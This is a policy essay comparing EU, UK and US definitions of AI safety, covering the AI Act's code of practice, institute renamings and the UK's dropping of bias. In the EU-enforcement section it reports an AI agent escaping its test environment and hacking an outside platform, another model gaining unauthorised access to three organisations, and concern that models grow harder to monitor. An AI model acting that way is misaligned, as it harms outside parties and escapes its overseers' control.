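# What counts as AI safety in the EU, the UK and the US: fundamental rights, security and "unbiased AI"

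## From a shared agenda in 2023 to three definitions of safety

Governments use "AI safety" to mean preventing harm from artificial intelligence. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all do some of this work on the most capable AI models, but they disagree about which harms it should cover. In the EU, a code of practice for developers lists risks to fundamental rights (the rights in the EU Charter, such as non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression) as well as risks such as biological weapons. A UK government institute studies weapons, cyberattacks and crime but does not focus on bias. The US government tests models for threats to national security, and separate rules allow its agencies to buy only "unbiased" language models, here meaning politically neutral ones.

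Most of the argument concerns *general-purpose AI models*. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, uses this term for models that can do many kinds of task and that companies can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### What the three agreed in 2023

In November 2023 the UK government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration is not binding, but it is the closest thing the EU, the UK and the US have to a common starting point.

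The third paragraph covers AI already used in daily life, in areas like housing, employment, education and justice. The signatories wrote that AI poses significant risks there too. They listed many issues that need attention, including human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias mitigation and privacy, and called all of them "critically important". The fourth paragraph covers frontier models. The signatories were worried about deliberate misuse and loss of control (a model that acts against human intentions), above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and acknowledged the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

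The EU, the UK and the US all endorsed one document that covers both catastrophic misuse and bias mitigation, but they did not necessarily agree on what safety means. The third paragraph lists safety as a separate item, between regulation and human oversight, which puts fairness and bias beside safety rather than within it. The phrase "safety risks" first appears with the frontier models, and the closing agenda for cooperation covers only frontier risk. The drafters also wrote twice that countries may differ in how they classify or approach risks, according to their own circumstances and laws. An EU official can cite the third paragraph for one view of safety and a British official the fourth for another, without either misreading the text.

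The Bletchley Declaration is also a diplomatic text, accepted by China and Saudi Arabia as well as France and the United States. Lists in such texts grow long because governments give up very little by adding an item. The declaration is decent evidence that in 2023 the EU, the UK and the US didn't object to listing bias and bioweapons together, but it offers little evidence that they ranked them alike. It doesn't mention the political neutrality of models, which now matters a good deal in Washington.

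### Safety and security

The UK and the US have both since removed the word "safety" from the names of their institutes, and the UK replaced it with "security". In ordinary English, safety covers harm from a system whether or not anyone intends it, while security covers harm caused by an adversary. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, notes that people speak of safety when an aircraft might be faulty and of security when someone might attack the airport. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security.

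*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses an example from computer science to show why the difference between safety and security matters in practice. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. Noise may garble some of the characters, so she attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a known formula. Bob computes it again, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that something went wrong on the way. This works well against noise, but an eavesdropper, Eve, can change the message and compute a new checksum to match, and Bob would not notice. To protect against Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key Eve does not have.

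Language models show the same pattern. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi et al., 2024) argues that the measures developers use to make models behave well reduce accidental harm but do not work well against people who try to defeat them. Testing only for accidental harm will miss this weakness.

Lin and colleagues then define safety as a system's avoidance of *unintended* harm and security as its resilience against intentional attack. A self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic but insecure because someone can hack it. A medical system that guards its data perfectly can still be unsafe because it is biased, so bias counts as a safety problem under these definitions.

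Few people in policy use such strict definitions. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes malicious use under safety, as Lin and colleagues note with some regret. "Security" is also used more broadly. Lin and colleagues use it to mean protecting the AI system from attackers, but ministers often use it to mean protecting the public from attackers who *use* the AI system, for example to develop a chemical weapon. In that case the model may be working as designed.

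The British government kept loss of control within the remit of its renamed security institute, although the strict definitions of security would exclude it, along with bias, because neither has an adversary behind it. In his statement to Parliament on the new name, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the technology secretary Peter Kyle warned that risks might come not only from malicious users but "from the models themselves", and he gave the institute a central part in dealing with them. Severity seems to explain the institute's remit better than the presence of an adversary does, but not fully. The UK government's press release on the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also lists fraud among the institute's concerns, and fraud is serious without being catastrophic.

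### Model and product

People who agree that a harm matters may still disagree about where to look for it. Suppose a company builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a general-purpose model, and the model scores the same CV lower when the applicant's name sounds foreign. A tester can find this flaw by testing the model alone, swapping names and comparing the scores. Whether anyone misses out on a job because of it depends on the product. The company might remove names before the model receives the CV, or have a recruiter read every application. In a coding assistant, the same flaw would not affect job applicants.

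Suppose instead that the model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. Every copy of the model has that ability. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), no product maker can withdraw the ability.

This is the main reason to assess weapons risks in the model and discrimination in the product. But this rule of thumb has exceptions. A filter in a product can block questions about nerve agents, and a bias in one popular model can appear in thousands of hiring tools at once.

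The AI Act regulates both uses of AI and the models themselves. Much of it classifies AI by use, treating uses as high-risk if they can seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, and developers of the most advanced ones must deal with *systemic risk*, roughly a large-scale risk specific to what those models can do. Fundamental rights come up in both sets of rules, so a European who worries about biased hiring can raise the concern under either. The Bletchley text makes much the same division, covering everyday uses in one paragraph and powerful models in the next.

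### How the positions came apart

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The EU, the UK, the US and 26 other countries endorse the Bletchley Declaration |
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The UK renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) |
| June 2025 | The US renames its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
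| July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) |
| July 2025 | President Trump signs an order against "woke AI" in the federal government |
| August 2026 | The AI Office, part of the Commission, gains the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| Autumn 2026 | The US renames CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

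Three of these events are name changes, which may or may not reflect a change in the work. When the UK institute opened in 2023, its founders promised to explore all the risks, including social harms, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In February 2025, days after an international AI summit in Paris, the UK government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the same press release, Kyle said that its work "won't change". The two statements are consistent if the institute had already been doing little on bias. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, more or less confirmed this when he said that its focus had been on security from the start.

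Reactions to the June 2025 renaming of the US AI Safety Institute were sharply divided. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation and speed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported a statement welcoming the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The remit in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) partly supports both views. The center still evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also charged with guarding American technology against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome.

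The renaming in autumn 2026 seems to have changed little besides vocabulary. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that SI in the order means whatever US law already defines as AI. The center had its new name by 12 October (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). It is part of the standards agency NIST, and its list of tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the list of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

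### Three positions and the instruments behind them

The EU wants developers of the most advanced models to consider risks to fundamental rights, in addition to the four risks that every signatory of the Code's safety chapter must assess: CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The UK wants its institute to study the most serious risks, especially those related to national security and crime, and not to focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US wants government testers to look for demonstrable threats to national security, and federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral.

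"Bias" has different meanings in these positions. The European concern with non-discrimination is about *discriminatory bias*, a model's tendency to treat people worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The American purchasing rule is about *ideological bias*, a tendency to favour one political or moral outlook. The British press release uses "bias" without defining it.

The three governments also use different tools. The AI Act is binding law. The Code is voluntary, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, but those that refuse must still obey the Act. The British institute is a research body inside the Cabinet Office. Its mission, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It has no regulatory powers, so it cannot fine a developer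 or block a release. The American purchasing rules bind companies only in their sales to the federal government, and the testing center works through voluntary agreements with developers.

This means that governments can differ on the scope of AI safety while agreeing about which harms are serious. EU lawmakers create a legal duty for companies when they add a harm to their list, whereas British ministers who leave one off theirs are only choosing what a few teams of scientists will work on. A British official could think that biased hiring tools do great damage and still not want the institute to study them, because experts in pathogens and hacking are the wrong people for that work.

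Some of the differences, though, are real disagreements. When he announced the renaming in June 2025, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been used under the guise of national security. The next month Trump signed the order that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes as a measure "to prevent woke AI in the Federal government". These are objections to the aims of earlier officials and developers, and a division of labour between agencies does not explain them.

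## How the EU's code brings fundamental rights into systemic risk

European lawmakers wrote fundamental rights into the AI Act's definition of systemic risk in 2024, a year before the Code came out. The Code could therefore set out how developers should handle risks to rights, but it could not leave them out. The final version, settled after long arguments over earlier drafts, requires every signatory to consider rights but allows it to conclude that none of the risks to them is systemic.

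### What makes a risk systemic

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) reprints the Act's definition of systemic risk, from Article 3(65), above its lists of risks. Under that definition, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record. The standard therefore rises as the technology improves, and a capability that met it in 2024 may no longer do so. The word "specific" could exclude harms to fundamental rights. Cheap old software can also discriminate, leak personal data and spread lies, so a strict reader could argue that none of these harms is specific to the most advanced models.

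A systemic risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market. This requirement exists because EU lawmakers passed the Act mainly under their power to regulate the single market. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU has much less room than the UK or the US to run AI safety as a branch of national security.

A risk can have this impact through the model's reach, or through actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model with hundreds of millions of users almost certainly has the necessary reach. Lawmakers listed rights alongside safety and public security and did not rank them. Because reasonably foreseeable effects count, a developer has to consider them before anyone is harmed.

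Finally, the risk must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through product makers to their users. A model's bias easily meets this condition when many hiring tools inherit it.

Lawmakers used computing power to decide which developers should prepare for these rules, because nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A developer can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Compute roughly indicates what a model can do, but not how fairly it treats people. A small model that marks down applicants from one ethnic group would normally stay outside these rules, even if half of Europe's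 recruiters used it.

Article 55 gives developers above the line four extra duties. According to a summary by the certification company Nemko, they must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep their models and the physical infrastructure secure. Lawmakers did not name particular harms, such as bioweapons or bias, in these duties. Each developer must work out which risks from its model are systemic, and the Code provides a procedure for doing so.

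### An open route and a fixed one

The procedure is in Measure 2.1, and a risk can get onto a developer's list by two routes.

On the open route, the developer starts by listing risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic. It works from the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which are the areas of harm in the Act's definition: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The drafters added examples that signatories "will draw upon", so a developer can't ignore them. The examples include risks to non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, public mental health, the environment, non-human welfare and democratic processes, and risks from major accidents, the concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

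When compiling this list, the developer must take account of outside research, what it knows about its own and similar models, and past incidents and near misses. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who support the Act's enforcement.

Next, the developer analyses the nature and sources of each risk. Appendix 1.2 lists three essential characteristics, taken from the Act's definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and it can spread at scale. Six more characteristics are "contributing": the risk grows with the model's capabilities, it grows with the model's reach, it can strike fast, it can set off other risks, it is hard to reverse, and a few people can cause disproportionate harm. An engineered pandemic has all six. Discrimination in hiring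 clearly has one, reach, and arguably one or two of the others. The appendix doesn't say how many contributing characteristics a risk must have, but the list fits sudden catastrophes better than slow, widespread unfairness.

Appendix 1.3 lists 37 sources of systemic risk, which are factors that might give rise to such a risk, alone or in combination. The Code divides them into a model's capabilities, its propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) and the circumstances of its release and use. Discriminatory bias is one of the propensities. By the Code's logic, it is a possible cause of a systemic risk, and the risk itself would be the damage to people's right to equal treatment.

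The developer uses this analysis to decide which risks are systemic. The code sets no numerical test or quota, so a developer could identify any number of systemic risks through the open route, including none.

Under the fixed route, the developer always lists the four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4 (CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation), whatever it thinks of them. The drafters chose the four by looking at the same types, characteristics and sources, and also took international approaches into account. That may be why most of the four would fit in the British institute's work plan.

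Rights appear in the safety chapter at several points, with very different consequences for the developer:

| Place in the chapter | What it has to do with rights | Consequence for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.1, types of risk | Fundamental rights are the fourth of five types | Must consider them |
| Appendix 1.1, examples | Non-discrimination, privacy, free expression, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images | Must draw on them when compiling risks |
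| Appendix 1.3, capabilities | Abilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of rights | Treats them as a possible source of risk |
| Appendix 1.3, propensities | Discriminatory bias; disregard for fundamental rights | Treats them as a possible source of risk |
| Appendix 1.4, manipulation | Manipulation could undermine rights, for example by exploiting people's protected characteristics | Must always assess manipulation |
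| Measure 9.3, incidents | Breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights | Must report them within 15 days |

Manipulation is the only one of the four specified risks whose description mentions fundamental rights. It covers the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. That might well include a model that helped a campaign write tailored lies for every member of a religious minority, but it doesn't include a model that marks down their job applications, because that harm doesn't come from persuasion.

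### A biased model and a bioweapons model

Two hypothetical models, A and B, were each trained with well over 10^25 FLOP. Model A rates job applicants from one ethnic group lower than equally qualified applicants from others. Model B can guide someone with little training through making a dangerous virus.

The developer of Model B has nothing to decide at this stage, because CBRN risks are on the fixed list. Their description covers models that make it much easier for malicious people to obtain such weapons. Even a developer that thought its model would not help such people would have to assess the risk and explain its conclusion to the AI Office.

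Model A has to take the open route. It passes the compiling stage because non-discrimination is one of the examples. It also fits two of the three essential characteristics well. The bias can spread to every product that contains the model, and it could plausibly affect the European labour market if enough employers use those products.

The risk can still fail the remaining criterion, specificity. Suppose the developer runs the same CVs through a small model from three years ago and finds the same gap in scores. It can then write in good faith that the bias comes from patterns in training data that models of all sizes pick up, and conclude that the harm is not specific to high-impact capabilities and the risk is therefore not systemic. The Code then requires no further analysis of this risk unless something changes.

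However, the same flaw could do new damage in a more capable model. Employers might have used the small model to pull keywords out of CVs, but they might let a frontier model read every application, hold the interviews and send the rejections unsupervised because it is so capable. The Act seems better read as covering this damage, even though the flaw is old. It requires the risk to be specific to advanced capabilities and defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, without requiring the underlying flaw to be new.

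Parts of the Code support the same reading. Signatories accept that they should consider, as far as they can foresee it, the software that others may build the model into, so it is not enough to say that a risk arises in the product. They also accept the precautionary principle for risks on which the data are poor, and promise to read Appendix 1 in good faith when in doubt. But the Code doesn't settle the question of specificity, and enforcement is too recent for the courts to have settled it.

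The developer therefore makes this decision, at least at first. Commitment 8 concerns who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study interpreting that commitment, distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk management, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring the work, and assuring that it is adequate. A company can be confident of complying if, among other things, the executive who supports and monitors risk work does not also run research or products. This separation protects the decision from some commercial pressure, though the executive still works for the company.

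Signatories report the result to the AI Office in a Model Report, which they normally submit by the time they release a model. In it they explain how they looked for risks of the five types, which systemic risks they found and why they identified them as such. The code does not require them to list the risks they rejected and give reasons. The AI Office can see a developer's record of its key decisions, but only if it requests it. The public gets only a summary, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A civil rights group might therefore never learn that a developer had considered discrimination as a risk and dismissed it.

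Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, treats this as a general weakness of the regime. Developers take positions on what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, but they don't have to disclose these positions as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating how developers make them. Three civil society groups raise a similar worry in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations. They are mainly concerned with cyberattacks and loss of control, but the argument is stronger for rights, because developers also decide whether a risk to rights is on the list at all.

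### What follows once a risk is on the list

If the developer of Model A accepts that the risk is systemic, its obligations become almost the same as those of Model B's developer. It must write scenarios of how the harm could come about. Under Commitment 3, it must also gather background information, test the model with state-of-the-art methods, model the paths to harm, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and continue monitoring after release.

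The tests would differ. For Model B, the developer might run a human uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a task with the model's help. For Model A, it might swap the names on CVs and compare the scores. The developer would probably learn more about hiring than about viruses from interviews with vulnerable groups, one of the research methods the drafters suggest.

Commitment 4 deals with how much risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the developer sets *systemic risk tiers*, or levels of risk, in its safety framework for every risk on the list, including those outside the four. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what the model can do, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. For Model B, the tiers could range from explaining textbook biology, through helping a beginner make a known pathogen, to helping experts design a new one.

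Bias doesn't rise in steps like this because it is a tendency, not an ability, and a more capable model may be more or less biased than its predecessor. Under the code, a developer may use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk and the risk is not one of the four. For Model A, the developer could commit to a maximum difference between the average scores of matched CVs. This exemption is sensible, but it leaves the developer free to choose the measure and propose the pass mark for its own model.

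The consequences of failing are the same for both. Under Measure 4.2, signatories go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. If they aren't, the developer must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, reduce the risk and repeat the assessment. In the worst case, a developer that lists discrimination and then finds too much of it has promised to withhold the whole model, even from customers who only want help writing code. This gives developers a strong incentive to exclude the risk during the analysis, when doing so has little downside for them.

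Commitment 5 covers mitigation and is clearly aimed at misuse. Signatories promise safety measures that withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Examples include filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and initially giving access only to vetted users. Better data and monitoring could reduce bias in hiring, but vetting users would do little, because the harm occurs in legitimate personnel departments that would pass any check.

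A developer that has dismissed a risk may still have to report an incident that results from it. Developers must report to the AI Office if their model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, whether or not they had identified the risk beforehand. They have 15 days from when they become aware of the model's part in the breach. The limit is ten days for a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Incidents also count as evidence the next time the developer goes through Measure 2.1. If a court found that an employer had discriminated with the help of Model A, the developer would have to report the breach and could hardly dismiss the risk on the same grounds again.

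However, someone has to notice the problem first, and rejected applicants rarely know how a computer scored them. The company that built the hiring tool is in a better position, and it can complain to the Commission if it believes the model's developer has broken Articles 53 to 55 (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). The Commission also has a complaint tool for individuals, but it is for AI systems, meaning finished products, that the AI Office supervises. The Act's rules for high-risk products such as hiring software will not apply until December 2027.

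### A voluntary code and a binding law

The Code is voluntary but the Act is binding, so a developer that does not sign the Code must show in some other way that it meets its duties under Article 55. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for showing compliance. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the Code as a tool for use while other bodies are still developing technical standards.

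The Code states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. This caveat could matter a good deal for fundamental rights. The duty in Article 55 depends on the Act's definition of systemic risk, not on the Code's procedure, so the AI Office could in principle find that a signatory had followed every step of Measure 2.1, dropped discrimination during the analysis, and still broken Article 55. Such a case would be hard to win against a developer that had documented its reasoning, but the possibility gives the AI Office some leverage in private talks, where most supervision happens.

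The duties on developers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, ask for access to a model and test it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the news site EUbusiness.

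The European Commission prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves its formal powers for cases in which these are not enough, according to its guidance page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can test a model itself if a developer's answers are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel sends it a formal alert about systemic risks. It can then ask for technical access to the model, including its source code. Detailed rules on such tests and on fines have been in force since 10 August (the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026)). These powers are not limited to the four specified risks. For example, the AI Office would have a legal basis for submitting a few thousand matched CVs to a frontier model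 as part of an inquiry into systemic risk.

The AI Office may not have enough staff to use its powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported 38 additional people for the AI Office as a whole. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase enforcement staff from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item. A unit of this size has to choose which risks and which large models to examine closely.

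### What the AI Office has asked about so far

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the press release on the new powers, lists five examples of large-scale harm that developers of the most advanced models must address. Four are the specified systemic risks, and the fifth is "threats to fundamental rights". This is a reasonable description of the Act, which covers threats to rights that qualify as systemic. Under the Code, though, only the four specified risks are certain to be included in every assessment, while a reader of the press release could easily think that all five are compulsory.

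The same press release announced Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. The Commission praised his work on the safety, verification and control of AI systems, and described these areas as "at the heart of the AI Office's mandate". His background suits an office that has to test frontier models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the EU, considered them not so simple in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies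 in the US, Europe and Asia received requests of some kind.

The Commission asked AI developers how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described these questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

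OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The questions to them concerned two incidents from the summer, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. In November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk's newsletter. It also asked about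 signs that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

None of these accounts mentions discrimination, privacy or freedom of expression. The copyright questions concern intellectual property, which the Charter protects, but they belong to a separate duty under Article 53 and are unrelated to systemic risk. Answers to the monitoring question could reveal harms to rights if developers look for them. The questionnaires may also cover more than Virkkunen described, because a general question about how a developer identifies systemic risks would include how it treats rights.

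The first four months are weak evidence of the AI Office's priorities. Its powers took effect just after models had broken into other companies' systems, and almost any regulator would have started with those break-ins. A request that a developer explain why it left discrimination off its list of risks would be better evidence, but so far nobody has reported one.

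## The UK position: an institute for security, not bias

The British government included bias in the founding plans of its AI institute in November 2023 and dropped it 15 months later. A minister could make this change with a press release because government policy papers, not a law, set the institute's remit. The EU would have to amend the AI Act to do something similar.

### Three accounts of one change

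Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute a week before the Bletchley summit. He wanted it to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023).

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper, lists four areas for early tests. One is dual-use capabilities, which malicious people could misuse, for example in hacking or chemistry. Another is societal impacts, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, psychological effects and damage to democracy. The other two are the strength of models' safeguards and loss of control. The paper also suggests that the institute might build tools to check training data for bias.

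The institute acted on at least some of this. In early 2024 it hired Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, to lead its work on societal impacts, according to the AI Safety Institute's third progress report. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the institute also invited grant applications on topics such as AI that reinforces biases in transport or emergency services.

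In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, and his department published three documents within ten days explaining the change, and their explanations don't quite match. In the press release of 14 February, the UK government wrote that the institute "will not focus on" bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) used almost the same words in a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He added that his department was dealing with those matters in other ways, and that the change met "public expectations" of such an institute. He gave no evidence for the claim about public expectations.

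On the same day, the UK government published Kyle's written statement to Parliament, in which he wrote that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". Read alone, the statement reads as if he had only changed the name, whereas the letter reads as if he had narrowed the remit.

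The founding paper and Summerfield's appointment both contradict "always" as a description of the remit. The word may still fairly describe where most of the effort went, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, framed it that way at the time.

The reference to freedom of speech is odder, because free speech was not one of the four areas in 2023. The closest topics were disinformation and trust in institutions. Kyle didn't explain the reference, but he may have been thinking of work on misinformation, which its opponents often call censorship.

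Meyer saw the whole change as part of a British effort to fall in line with President Trump. In the same week, the UK had joined the US in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that the British government objected to the text because it lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about security. The timing fits Meyer's view but is weak evidence for it. Meyer also wrongly thought that the institute was dropping the risk of AI "running amok".

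### The case for a narrow remit

Ministers never argued for the narrow remit at length, but their documents contain the makings of a good argument.

The founders of the UK institute wanted it to do research that others could not or would not do. In its founding paper, ministers argued that only governments can run national security tests, because these require very sensitive information. To judge whether a model gives real help with a nerve agent, for example, testers have to know which steps are difficult and whether the model's answers are right, and a government can't share that knowledge with a university. But a university team can test a model for bias in hiring with a few hundred CVs and a list of names.

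The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* now applies similar criteria. It gives priority to harms that are severe and widespread or threaten national security, that the most advanced capabilities make worse, and that a government body is best placed to study. Discrimination could be widespread enough to meet the first criterion, but it does not easily meet the other two. The institute has a little over 100 technical staff, so it has to leave out most topics.

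The other half of the argument is about who should judge bias. Experts can disagree about how much a model helps an attacker, but more evidence will usually narrow the disagreement. Whether a model is biased, however, depends partly on what people think is fair, and a team of government scientists with close ties to the intelligence services is a poor choice to settle that for the country. Ministers are better placed because they answer to voters, as are regulators and courts because they apply laws that Parliament has passed. Kyle's phrase about "deciding what counts as bias" suggests that he had a similar argument in mind.

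It would be a mistake to treat both halves as equally strong.

The point about secret knowledge is strong. The point about who decides is weaker, because the institute could measure bias without ruling on it. It could report how differently a model scores matched CVs and leave regulators to judge whether the difference is unlawful. It already works this way on other risks. Under its founding paper, it doesn't declare any system "safe" and isn't responsible for decisions to release one.

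### Two objections and the replies

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" to see attention to bias explicitly cut from the AI Security Institute's scope. He warned that a range of harms the government had promised to tackle might go unaddressed, and that it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for them. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and thought inaction could turn the public against AI.

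Kyle gave the government's answer in his letter, naming two programmes in his department: the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and work on AI assurance, meaning checks that AI systems are fit to use.

This only partly answers the charge that the government had no plan. As Kyle described them, one programme helps people build remedies and the other promotes responsible adoption. Neither involves government scientists testing the most advanced models for bias, which is what the institute's founders had planned. In July 2026 the government announced that it would scrap the department and move AI policy to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026).

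However, scandals like the ones Birtwistle cited tend to arise in particular products and public services, and an institute that tests general-purpose models might well have missed them. His concern about a gap therefore depends largely on whether equality law and other regulators cover the harms the institute leaves out.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, had a different objection. She welcomed the possibility that the UK institute might investigate the risks of using frontier models in defence. Such models have security flaws, she argued, and adversaries can extract sensitive data from them. But she feared that "under the banner of security" the government would examine them superficially and approve them before they were ready. She wanted evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships", and the press release announcing the institute's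 new name also announced a partnership between the government and Anthropic.

Kyle did not mention AI Now in the letter or the statement, but parts of the statement bear on what Khlaaf said. He defended partnerships with companies as the way for the government to run scientifically informed tests, and he promised that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The founding paper is also relevant because it rules out certifying any system as safe, so the institute can't approve one too early.

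Officials can still use a test as reassurance. In September 2026, when MPs were asking about the dangers of AI, a Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but didn't mention what the testers had found, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. This suggests that its scrutiny isn't purely superficial, but it doesn't make the institute independent of the companies.

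### What the institute studies

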